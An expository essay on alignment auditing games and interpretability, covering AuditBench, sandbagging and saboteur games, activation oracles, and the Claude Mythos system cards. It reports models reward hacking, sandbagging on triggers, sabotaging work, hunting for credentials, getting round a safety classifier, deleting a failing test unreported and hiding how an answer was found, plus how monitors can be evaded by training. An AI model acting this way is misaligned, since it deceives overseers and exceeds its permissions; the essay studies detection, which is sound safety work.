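Even a long or incomplete explanation of a model is useful to an auditor if it helps them find a fault. Researchers test whether explanations do this with auditing games, in which one team plants a behaviour in a model and another looks for it. The first team knows what it planted, so it can check the auditors' conclusions. Some auditors can only chat with the model, while others also get its training data or activations, so researchers can compare how much each kind of access helps.

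Most later auditing games follow *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, which Marks and colleagues published in March 2025. They used a model that exploited flaws in how developers score a model's behaviour, known as reward hacking, and trained it further to conceal this objective. Three of the four teams that looked for the objective found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Nobody knows how to produce an account of a whole model, so partial evidence was evidently enough.

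One of the techniques that Marks and colleagues introduced needs no access to the model's activations. It has a chat model write the user's side of a conversation instead of the assistant's side, which it normally writes. A model that has learned to withhold information when writing as the assistant may still reveal it when writing as the user.

People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes language-model agents that play it instead. A single agent found the hidden objective in 13 per cent of attempts, and often failed because it fixated on an early guess. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42 per cent. Interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data were both key to success. In one investigation,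 an agent guessed from an interpretability tool's output that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by testing the model. Anthropic had used this game to develop the agent, so its success rate on other models could be quite different.

### Fifty-six models with fourteen behaviours

One game can't show how well a method works in general, so Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, and made four versions of each. The behaviours include flattering users and quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers trained the models on either 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour or 40,000 invented documents that described it. The resulting models often admitted the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them not to, using either a milder or a tougher method.

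The auditor was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to make ten guesses, and it succeeded if any was right. It audited each model 16 times with each set of tools.

| What the agent could do besides chat | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Have the model continue plain text, using prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Have the model write the user's messages, using prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
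| Choose the first words of the model's answers, with a helper model's suggestions | 51.6% |
| Adjust the model's activations to make it more honest | 22.3% |

None of the three best tools examines the model's internals. Their advantage comes from a helper model that tries many different prompts. Without it, they did no better than ordinary chat.

Tools that read or alter activations did worse. On models trained with documents and the milder method, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On models trained with the tougher method, they lowered it by three to four percentage points. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall, though they helped with one behaviour, a bias against AI regulation. On one version of the model with that bias, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 audits by chatting alone, 8 of 16 when it could also see the active features, and 15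 of 16 with the best outside tools.

The agent sometimes failed to make use of a relevant feature. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. Raw output from the internal tools was also too long and noisy for the agent to use, so Sheshadri and colleagues had to filter it in several stages. They collected the features from only 50 generic prompts, which would probably miss any feature that is active only in unusual circumstances. The results therefore depend on how the agent used the features as well as on which features were available.

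Interpretability played a larger role in Anthropic's earlier game. That game used different models, tools and planted behaviours, so the best tool may depend on the game. *AuditBench* poses a problem for both standards of explanation, because the most successful auditors didn't explain how the model worked at all.

### Games that include innocent models

Every model in *AuditBench* has a planted behaviour, and the agent is not penalised even if it is wrong nine times out of ten. Real auditors also have to recognise when a model has no fault. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested this with five models, two of which were sandbagging, or hiding their abilities during tests. The other three were not sandbagging, but two of them had harmless habits meant to attract suspicion, such as overusing double negatives.

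The sandbagging models were called Cedar and Oak. Cedar imitated a much smaller model unless the prompt began with a password. Oak underperformed only on hacking exercises, and only when the prompt listed its tools with the usual four-space indentation. It performed much better with two-space indentation.

The auditors first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and use linear probes for deception. They classified only Oak correctly. They suspected all three innocent models and were confident that only Cedar was fit for deployment. The probes would have led to somewhat better predictions, but double negatives also triggered them, and the auditors didn't trust them enough to use their results. The rules also forbade training a model specifically to evade tools that inspect its internals, so the probes might do worse against a model trained that way.

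The auditors then had another 80 person-hours, during which they could also train the models. Cedar did much better on the tests after training on a single correct answer, which revealed that it was sandbagging. The auditors also cleared one innocent model but became less sure about Oak, so they finished with two of the five right. They didn't have time to try the same training on hacking exercises. Taylor and colleagues later found that this training restored both sandbaggers' full performance. It sometimes improved innocent models too, so developers may find it easier to remove sandbagging than to detect it.

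In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) describe an auditing game at Anthropic. They trained three models to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data, and mixed them with two that had no such training. A human auditor working with an automated agent correctly identified all five within two hours. But the researchers hadn't trained the three models to hide their sabotage.

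The agent alone would have caught only one of the three saboteurs. It had produced about 2,100 transcripts, and it nearly always flagged the sabotage in its notes on individual transcripts. For two of the saboteurs, however, it left this evidence out of its overall report, and the sabotage made no visible difference to the average scores. The human auditor, who knew where to look, found these rare cases by reading the transcripts with the highest scores for worrying behaviour.

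### Models trained to read other models

A newer tool lets auditors ask questions in plain language about a model's activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to answer such questions from another model's activations. They tried it on a model trained to play Taboo, a game in which the player must get someone to guess a word without saying it. The oracle's answers revealed the model's aim and its secret word, "tree". In *AuditBench*, oracles were among the strongest internal tools, and on the model biased against AI regulation they helped the agent succeed in 14 of 16 audits.

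Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, added a step that people can inspect. Their tool has two parts, an encoder that turns activations into a short list of concepts and a decoder that answers questions using only that list. For an activation vector $a$, the encoder computes

$$a' = W_{\text{emb}}\,\mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}\,a + b\big).$$

The expression in brackets scores each of 32,768 concepts. TopK keeps the 16 highest scores and sets the rest to zero, and $W_{\text{emb}}$ turns the result into a vector the decoder can use. The encoder does not receive the question as input, so the concepts it selects must be useful for many different questions.

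Huang and colleagues trained the two parts together on ordinary web text. They cut each passage into three pieces of 16 tokens and gave the first two to the model under study, Llama 3.1 8B. The decoder received the concepts active during the middle piece and had to predict the last piece. This training needs no human labels, so researchers can use as much text as they like. Afterwards they trained the decoder to answer questions about what the model assumed about its users.

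The list of concepts is short, since naming 16 out of 32,768 takes at most 240 bits per token, plus whatever their strengths require. But the decoder is a copy of the 8-billion-parameter model with some additional weights, and the encoder's two large matrices contain another 268 million numbers, so the two together are larger than the model they are used to study. An auditor may learn from the decoder's answers what the model has detected or is about to do, but the answers don't describe the steps by which the model gets there.

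These answers can still be useful. Huang and colleagues asked the model for large prime numbers, such as the 9,973rd, and included the answer in the prompt as a "top-secret shortcut". When they asked afterwards whether it had used a shortcut, its reply tended to describe a made-up mathematical trick. The decoder was much better than the model at revealing the hint. They also disguised requests for dangerous instructions as part of a story about a dream. Half of the time, the decoder correctly identified what the model was about to do, while every other method did so less than 30 per cent of the time.

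### Whether a trained reader avoids the choice

Leo Gao wants researchers to aim for full understanding, while pragmatic researchers prefer to work on safety tasks where they can measure success. In *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, Steinhardt (2025) argues that trained readers offer the benefits of both. Training a reader to predict everything about a model would reward it for understanding the model completely, and with enough data and computing power it presumably would. People would only need its answers to their own questions, which they could often check by experiment. Huang and colleagues, including Steinhardt, write that such a reader's "competence implies understanding".

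On this view, a tool that reads a network doesn't have to be short or understandable piece by piece. Steinhardt values sparse features because people can inspect them, whether or not they solve superposition. He would also reward assistants directly for making claims that people can test.

One objection is that this replaces one opaque system with another, since any understanding the reader has of the model is in billions of weights that nobody can read. Competence may also imply less than Huang and colleagues hope, because a trained reader can give correct answers for misleading reasons, like the probe that found dog heads in a layer without a dog-head detector. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026) describes a problem called text inversion. Oracles spend most of their training predicting the text near an activation, so they can often answer a question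 by reconstructing that text and drawing conclusions from it. Their answers may then contain nothing that an auditor couldn't have learned from the conversation. The paper also reports that oracles' answers were often too vague to be proved wrong, and that oracles confidently made things up when pushed to be specific.

In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce these problems. Their most effective change was to train oracles on questions about what a model would go on to think, written so that the text so far wouldn't reveal the answer. The improved oracles were less vague but still hallucinated frequently.

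Asking an oracle the same question several times can show which answers to trust. In a test with secret words, an oracle gave the right word 46.6 per cent of the time. When Bauer and colleagues kept only answers on which at least eight of ten attempts agreed, 94.3 per cent of the remaining answers were right, but only 19.4 per cent of cases still had an answer. The filtered oracle therefore found the right word in about 18 per cent of all cases. An auditor can treat the filtered answers as serious leads, but can conclude very little when no answer passes the filter.

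Repeated questions don't always expose an error. *When activation oracles learn not to read* reports that fine-tuning an oracle can make it unable to report a particular concept. Another oracle can still read the concept from the same activations, but the fine-tuned one usually gives a confident wrong answer.

Huang and colleagues respond to the charge of opacity by arguing that people can check the decoder's answers against the list of concepts. For example, Llama 3.1 8B often ranks 9.11 above 9.9. When the researchers asked the decoder what else the model was considering, about 30 per cent of its answers mentioned times and dates, and date-related concepts were among the most active in over 90 per cent of cases. Earlier experiments had shown that suppressing neurons related to dates corrects the error, which is independent evidence that the decoder was right.

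Another example is less convincing. When the model refused harmful requests, it usually cited the user's safety, but about half the time the decoder attributed the refusal to legal liability. In 48 of 50 cases, one of the most active concepts had a label that mentioned legal contexts. That label also mentioned full stops and references to future events, so the concept might be active on a lot of harmless text too.

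The list of concepts can also omit information an auditor needs. When Huang and colleagues removed the bottleneck and gave the decoder the activations directly, it identified the danger in one disguised request more than three times as often. Auditors may therefore have to accept worse answers to get ones they can check.

Like sparse dictionaries, trained readers handle rare behaviour poorly, because they learn from a sample of text. Huang and colleagues used only 72 million tokens for their main experiments. Steinhardt's argument for complete understanding concerns what happens with unlimited data, so auditors can take little reassurance from it today about a secret trigger.

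*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that uses a language model to put activations into words. According to the abstract, auditing agents with this tool outperformed baselines on a deliberately misaligned model and could succeed without access to its training data. Tools that interpret activations may therefore become more useful to auditors than *AuditBench* suggests.

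### What a clean audit is worth

These games show that auditors can find a fault using partial, local evidence. They are less informative about audits that find nothing. Auditors in a game usually know that somebody has planted a fault, so they have a good reason to keep looking, while auditors of an ordinary model have to decide when to stop without knowing whether there is one.

Planted faults may also be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, interpretable part of a model's representations, while a fault that develops during ordinary training may be more diffuse. Taylor and colleagues suggest that natural faults may sometimes be easier to find, because if a model learns to sandbag on its own, its strategy might show up in its written reasoning, while a model trained directly to sandbag needn't reason about it.

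A clean audit is evidence that a model has no hidden fault only to the extent that the audit would have found one. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 models have a hidden fault, and auditors find 58 per cent of them, the success rate of the best tool in *AuditBench*. They find 58 of the faulty models and miss 42. If they never flag a model that has no fault, they clear 942 models, of which 42 are faulty. A clean audit therefore reduces the chance of a fault from 10 per cent to about 4.5 per cent.

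In general, if $m$ is the miss rate and $f$ is the share of innocent models that the auditors wrongly accuse, then

$$\text{odds of a fault after a clean audit} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{m}{1-f}.$$

The table starts from a 10 per cent chance of a fault and assumes no false accusations.

| Audit | Miss rate | Chance of a fault after a clean audit |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all tools on the hardest type of model in *AuditBench* | 77.8% | 8.0% |
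| Chat only, over all models | 64.5% | 6.7% |
| Best outside tool, over all models | 42.0% | 4.5% |
| Hypothetical audit that finds 99% of faults | 1.0% | 0.1% |

The figures from *AuditBench* somewhat overstate the auditors' performance. The agent always made ten guesses, so it never reported that a model had no planted behaviour. Using its success rate in this way assumes that someone could check every guess and tell which were right.

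False accusations also make a clean audit less informative. If the auditors with the best tool accused half of the innocent models, they would clear 450 innocent models and the 42 faulty ones, so a cleared model would have an 8.5 per cent chance of being faulty. In the first part of the sandbagging game, the auditors suspected every innocent model, and the only model they cleared was a sandbagger.

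Repeating the audit might help a lot or not at all. If each attempt had an independent 42 per cent chance of missing a fault, six clean audits would reduce a 10 per cent chance of a fault to about 0.06 per cent. But if the method always finds the same 58 per cent of faults and misses the rest, six clean audits leave the chance at 4.5 per cent, the same as one. The truth is probably somewhere in between. The agent in *AuditBench*, using only chat, found an excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 audits, compared with the single success in 16 on the model biased against AI regulation. Adding a different method is therefore likely to help more than repeating the same one.

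Small games also leave the miss rate very uncertain. Treutlein and colleagues' auditor caught all three saboteurs, but an auditor who misses 63 per cent of saboteurs would still have about a 5 per cent chance of doing the same. At that miss rate, an audit that found no sabotage would lower the estimated chance of sabotage only from 10 per cent to about 6.5 per cent. Taylor and colleagues decline to estimate a detection rate because they had only ten models, including five from a practice game, and one team of auditors.

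Even a precise miss rate applies only to faults like the ones in the game. If auditors missed natural faults twice as often as planted ones, the best tool's miss rate would be 84 per cent, and a clean audit would leave an 8.5 per cent chance of a fault. If the fault were a secret trigger that none of the auditors' methods could detect, the miss rate would be 100 per cent and a clean audit would be no evidence against it. Researchers can measure the miss rate for planted faults because they have a list of them, but to measure it for natural faults they would need to know which ones the auditors had missed.

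## Interpretability in the safety assessment of released models

Unlike the organizers of an auditing game, a developer about to release a new model doesn't know what is wrong with it, and has to judge from incomplete evidence whether it is safe enough. Developers describe this evidence in system cards, long documents they publish with new models. The card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic released to a limited group of users in April 2026, has about 30 pages on what researchers found inside the model.

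Earlier versions of the model, which Anthropic's employees had been using, sometimes took drastic steps to finish a task, such as searching a computer's memory for credentials they hadn't been given. In rare cases they then hid what they had done. Transcripts showed what the model did but often not whether it had represented the action as forbidden, and Anthropic used interpretability largely to find that out.

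### Searching part of a catalogue

The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on one layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model. They used an automated process to pick out features for concepts they had chosen in advance, including deception, unsafe behaviour and awareness of being tested, and added others they had noticed while investigating particular transcripts. They didn't try to read the whole dictionary. Someone who holds the local standard would expect to use a catalogue in much this way.

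They then sampled transcripts from post-training, the later stage in which developers turn a text predictor into an assistant. They flagged a transcript if a feature's highest activation was in the top 1 per cent compared with a reference set. A language model sorted the flagged transcripts into groups, and the researchers dropped the groups in which the feature was active for an uninteresting reason, such as the model writing a story about deception. After further filtering, people read the most worrying transcripts.

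The filtering matters because, if the training transcripts resembled the reference set and the researchers used 100 independent features, about 63 per cent of ordinary transcripts would be flagged by at least one feature.

In one flagged episode, a feature for "strategic manipulation" was active while the model searched for files that showed how its work would be scored. In another, the model had to delete some files but lacked the tool because of a bug, so it emptied them instead. A feature for guilt over wrongdoing was active while it considered emptying them. Anthropic worried that rewarding such solutions could teach the model to ignore restrictions.

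These are presence claims, and anyone with the transcripts can check what the model did. A language model might therefore have found these episodes by reading the transcripts, without using any features. The features add evidence about how the model represented its actions, but that evidence is harder to interpret.

For example, a safety classifier once stopped the model from putting a dangerous setting into a script. The model agreed that the block was right, then planned a script that let the user add the setting later. Features for evasion and secrecy were active, although the text mentioned neither. The researchers also used an activation verbalizer, which puts activations into words and is related to the activation oracles described earlier. Its output suggested that the model was treating the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the features tracked the model getting around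 a check, and did not show that the model represented this as wrong. Someone who had seen only the feature labels could easily have concluded that the model did represent it as wrong.

### A correct label that doesn't predict the effect

In another session, a user asked the model to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature, which required credentials the model didn't have. When the model reported the problem, the user replied that the model had managed to do this before. The model then looked for credentials in several places and finally tried to extract them from the memory of another running program. A feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" was active on and off throughout and peaked when the model suggested tools for copying that program's memory.

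The researchers tested this feature's effect by steering, which means adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the model's activations, or subtracting it, and letting the model continue. The results partly supported both the idea that the feature drives the model to write risky code and the idea that it works as a warning.

| Change to the feature | Prediction if it drives risky behaviour | Prediction if it is a warning | What happened |
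|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthened | More searching for credentials | Less | Less, because the model often refused to go on |
| Weakened | Less searching for credentials | More | Less, because the model pursued the task by ordinary means |

In the experiment that Anthropic describes in the card, weakening the feature for security risks and unsafe code made the model search for credentials less. The blog Astral Codex Ten instead wrote, in its summary of the card, that the model became even more aggressive when Anthropic blocked these features.

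Anthropic thinks the feature represents both the idea of a risky action and a negative association with it. Strengthening it a little can make the idea more prominent, while strengthening it a lot triggers a refusal. In some other settings, moderate strengthening increased misbehaviour, and only stronger steering reduced it. The researchers also compared the feature with directions that represent emotions. The ten most similar were all negative and intense, with "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged" at the top. But even these had a similarity of only 0.13, where 1 means the same direction, so the comparison only modestly supports an explanation proposed after the results were known.

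This experiment is a useful test of the local standard because the label described the feature's content correctly, but the researchers couldn't use it to predict what changing the feature would do. Bricken and colleagues had asked for both kinds of description, and this result shows why both are needed. A developer who removed the feature because of its label would have got the desired result on this transcript, but the same change might make the model less likely to refuse something else. Steering is also a crude test, since it adds the same vector at every token and may push the activations into states that rarely occur in normal use.

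The names of emotions were misleading too, since an auditor who knew only the names would probably have predicted the reverse of their effects. The researchers took real sessions in which the model had done something destructive, such as deleting files without permission, cut them off just before that point, and let the model continue. Adding directions for "peaceful" or "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and do more damage. Directions for frustration and paranoia had the opposite effect.

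Catalogue entries would be more useful if they described each feature's effects as well as its content, but those effects depend on the feature's strength and on the situation. Testing five strengths in ten kinds of situation takes 50 experiments per feature, or 1.5 billion for a dictionary of 30 million features. An auditor could feasibly run these experiments for the few dozen features that matter most to the audit. However, Anthropic found that the effects of individual features often changed during post-training, so the auditor would have to repeat the experiments as the model changed.

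They also had trouble using features to explain why some kinds of misbehaviour became more common during post-training. In some cases they made more progress by searching the training data for telltale phrases and commands. These searches suggested that the data had directly rewarded very similar behaviour.

### What it means when no feature is active

In another episode in the card, the model had instructions not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. While debugging something else, it wrote a search that was too broad, and the answer appeared in the results. The model submitted that number without disclosing how it had found it, and widened its margin of error so that the estimate would look "tight but not implausibly tight".

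That phrase comes from the model's written reasoning, so discovering the cover-up didn't require interpretability. The internal evidence matched that reasoning. Features for cheating became active once the answer appeared, and features for avoiding suspicion were active when the model chose its margin of error. The verbalizer's output also mentioned the need to avoid appearing to know the answer.

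The researchers also found that no worrying feature was active while the model wrote the search, which Anthropic takes as a sign that the model found the answer by accident. This is a narrow claim that the model was not trying to find the answer at that moment, and it is plausible because the model was working on an unrelated problem.

In another case, the researchers interpreted a missing feature differently. The model had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its solution broke a sixth test, so it deleted that test's file and didn't mention the deletion in its report. On about a tenth of the tokens, the verbalizer's output referred to how a grader would judge the work, although the model's text never discussed grading. The sparse autoencoder showed no feature for awareness of a grader. Anthropic trusts the verbalizer here and suspects that the autoencoder's dictionary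 may be too small to include such a feature.

Both interpretations may be correct. But if the dictionary can lack a feature for awareness of a grader, it can presumably lack others too, so the absence of active features is weaker evidence of an accident. How much weaker depends on what share of deliberate searches the dictionary would reveal, which nobody knows. Suppose there was initially a 20 per cent chance that the model was deliberately looking for the answer. If the dictionary would reveal 95 per cent of deliberate searches and never raise a false alarm, seeing no active feature would lower that chance to about 1 per cent. If it would reveal only 60 per cent, the chance would still be about 9 per cent.

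Anthropic warns that the verbalizer may invent details, and counts a concept as well supported only if it comes up consistently, preferably on several tokens. The researchers made the verbalizer from an earlier version of Mythos Preview, so it may share the model's blind spots. Astral Codex Ten points out that a copy of a model is an odd choice for judging whether that model is plotting against you. The researchers also did not test whether the internal references to a grader affected the model's behavior.

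### Hiding the signs of a test

A model that recognises tests could behave well only when it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such recognition in Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, before its release. They found cases in which the model's activations indicated that it recognised it was being evaluated, although it didn't mention this.

The researchers applied the verbalizer to transcripts of automated audits of Mythos Preview, after removing those that openly mentioned evaluation or monitoring. About 8 per cent of the model's turns showed awareness of being tested, most of it unspoken, and another 9 per cent were ambiguous. About 29 per cent of conversations showed unspoken awareness, but in ordinary coding sessions only 7 of roughly 2,700 turns did. These figures are uncertain because a separate probe for the same concept agreed only weakly with the verbalizer.

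The researchers then tried to suppress this awareness. They built three directions by comparing pairs of prompts, such as one in which an AI agent recognises a test and a similar one in which it doesn't. They subtracted each direction from the model's activations during the audits, and used directions unrelated to safety as a control.

Misbehaviour increased moderately. The largest increase was in helping people misuse the model, with smaller increases in obeying harmful instructions from its operator and in deceiving users. No transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception, and Anthropic reports limited effects on power-seeking and self-preservation. The overall rate of misbehaviour stayed below that of unsuppressed Claude Opus 4.6.

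This experiment comes closest of any in the card to using interpretability to support an absence claim. A model that doesn't deceive anyone even when it can't recognise a test is more reassuring than one that merely passes. The method needs neither a complete catalogue nor a short explanation of the model, because the researchers only have to change one thing inside it and count the behaviours that result.

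How reassuring the result is depends on how much of the model's awareness of being tested the researchers removed. Astral Codex Ten notes that it could have been 1 per cent or all of it. Suppose a model recognises 30 per cent of tests and never misbehaves in them, but misbehaves in 10 per cent of the rest. It then misbehaves in 7 per cent of tests overall. Suppressing half of the recognition would raise this to 8.5 per cent, and suppressing all of it would raise it to 10 per cent. A researcher who saw only the rise from 7 to 8.5 per cent couldn't tell how much further the rate would go.

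Another possible explanation for the increase in misuse is that suppressing the direction for tests also makes it harder for the model to recognise a dangerous request. In one audit, the model played a shopping assistant on a fictional darknet market, and a user asked it to buy weapons-grade uranium. The model refused, and the verbalizer's output described the conversation as a safety evaluation. A request like this is suspicious partly for the same reasons that it looks like a test. The control directions don't rule out this explanation, because they are unrelated to tests or dangerous requests.

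### What Anthropic claims is absent

Later system cards also use interpretability mainly to claim that a particular representation is present in the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 concludes from evidence in the model's internals that the model still represents some reckless actions as transgressive while taking them. It also finds that the model is often aware of being tested or graded and doesn't always mention it.

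Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) comes much closer to claiming that a problem is absent, stating that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely". Misalignment here means that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. Anthropic bases the claim on its experience with earlier models and with deliberately adversarial training processes, an analysis of how it trained the models being assessed, and its alignment assessment. Interpretability contributes most directly to the alignment assessment, as one of several kinds of evidence.

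For severe misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, Anthropic argues instead that the expected harm is low and that its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe. A model with a secret trigger, such as the year-triggered models, would fall into this category. The claim about harm is easier to defend than a claim that no such trigger exists, because it can be true even if one does.

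By August, Anthropic had also raised its estimate of the overall risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". In the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which refers back to the *Risk Report*, Anthropic attributes the change to the models' behaviour in recently disclosed incidents during cybersecurity evaluations.

Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 keeps the estimate at "low". The main evidence of safety in the company's announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), is the model's record score on an automated audit with thousands of simulated scenarios. Anthropic concedes there that its alignment testing still has limits. METR (2026), an organisation that also tested the model before its release, examined whether the model could greatly speed up AI research and did not try to assess its alignment.

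Anthropic therefore doesn't base its absence claim on interpretability alone. Other developers may use such evidence differently, and one company's documents can't show what is normal in the industry.

Anthropic has also documented an assessment that missed serious faults. Before its employees could use Mythos Preview as an agent inside the company, specialists in alignment, interpretability and security spent 24 hours testing it. They ran a dozen or so checks, including an audit in which they suppressed the model's awareness of being tested. They found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead. Anthropic later acknowledged that it found the most concerning behaviours only through monitored use. The tests had included too few long sessions, and the worst behaviours were rare.

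The finding about goals may still have been right. Anthropic is fairly confident that the model was taking unwanted shortcuts to finish its tasks and had no hidden aim. But the model could still cause harm without one, as it did in one incident when it shut down an employee's evaluation jobs by mistake.

It is also hard to confirm that a rare behaviour has gone away. Monitoring found clear cover-ups by earlier versions in fewer than one in a million coding transcripts, and none by the final version. If the rate were one in two million for both the earlier and final versions, Anthropic would still have a 37 per cent chance of finding no cover-ups in two million transcripts from the final version.

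### How useful partial evidence is

In his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set the company the goal that by 2027 interpretability "can reliably detect most model problems". He would like to give each new model a "brain scan", a check-up very likely to find problems such as a tendency to lie or seek power. Developers would use it together with other methods, much as doctors use scans to diagnose a disease and follow its treatment. His own forecast was more cautious than the company's goal, and he would bet strongly on a reliable scan only within five to ten years.

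Detecting most problems is a weaker aim than showing that a particular one is absent, and it may not require a complete catalogue of the model's features. Amodei says that researchers had found over 30 million features in a medium-sized model, but that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. On those numbers, they had found at most about 3 per cent. A scan could still detect most problems if they usually involve common concepts, such as deception, which even an incomplete catalogue is likely to include, but it would be much less useful for finding a secret trigger.

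Neel Nanda is more pessimistic about reliability. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, he argues that developers should use interpretability methods alongside other safeguards but shouldn't count on them to catch a deceptive model. In December 2025 his team set out what it called a "pragmatic vision" for the field, which prioritizes measurable progress on safety tasks over fully explaining the model. A participant in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* had similarly asked researchers to try to do something useful with interpretability and compare the results with those of other methods.

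The work on Mythos Preview does fairly well by this measure. Monitoring features helped the researchers find problems in training, some of which they corrected, and the verbalizer revealed references to graders that the model's text left out. None of this required a short description of the model. But most of these results lack a comparison with other methods, and a plain text search sometimes traced misbehaviour to its source better than studying features did.

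The weakness of the pragmatic approach is that the tasks researchers can score today may not resemble the faults they are most worried about. Barez and colleagues say it is unclear whether current mechanistic methods are good enough for the serious failures that behavioural methods handle badly. Developers most need another safeguard against those failures. Gao prefers full understanding partly because of a similar worry, that methods tuned to current models may stop working on later ones.

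### Training against the signal

Partial evidence can also lose its value when developers use it in training. Sharkey warned that a network penalised for having a feature may learn to represent the same thing in a form that the interpretability method misses. Astral Codex Ten explains that the simplest way is to store the concept in a different direction. A penalty applied after the main training may have a similar effect, because the model can use related concepts that the detector doesn't cover. The monitor then detects nothing, just as it would if the training had worked.

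Anthropic says that it never used feature activations as a direct training signal for Mythos Preview, but it did sometimes correct problems in training that the features had revealed. This can make the features less informative even if the model doesn't learn to evade them. Suppose a model has 100 faults and the features reveal 60. After the developer fixes those 60, the features show nothing wrong, although 40 faults remain. One remedy is to reserve some detectors for a final check. Anthropic takes a similar precaution with its other assessments. Except for its review of training behaviour, they don't use the same tools and prompts as training.

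Readers outside the company can't judge how often such checks fail. Developers choose which findings to publish, and the flagged episodes in the Mythos Preview card are a few of many. Most of the internal analyses also concern earlier versions of the model. Amodei suggests that governments require companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release, although he thinks it is too early to make such tests compulsory. Even with this disclosure, outsiders would not know how many faults the checks had missed.

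That number matters for Amodei's goal, because nobody can tell whether a method detects most problems without knowing how many there are. One could try to estimate the total the way ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake, by marking the fish in one catch and counting how many marked fish appear in a second. Suppose interpretability finds 30 faults in a model and behavioural tests find 40, with 20 faults in common. Interpretability has found half of the faults that the tests found. If the two methods are independent, it has probably found about half of all the faults, so the total is about 60. Together the methods have found 50, which leaves about 10 undiscovered. But a secret trigger that neither method can detect appears in neither count, so the estimate would be 60 whether or not the model had one.
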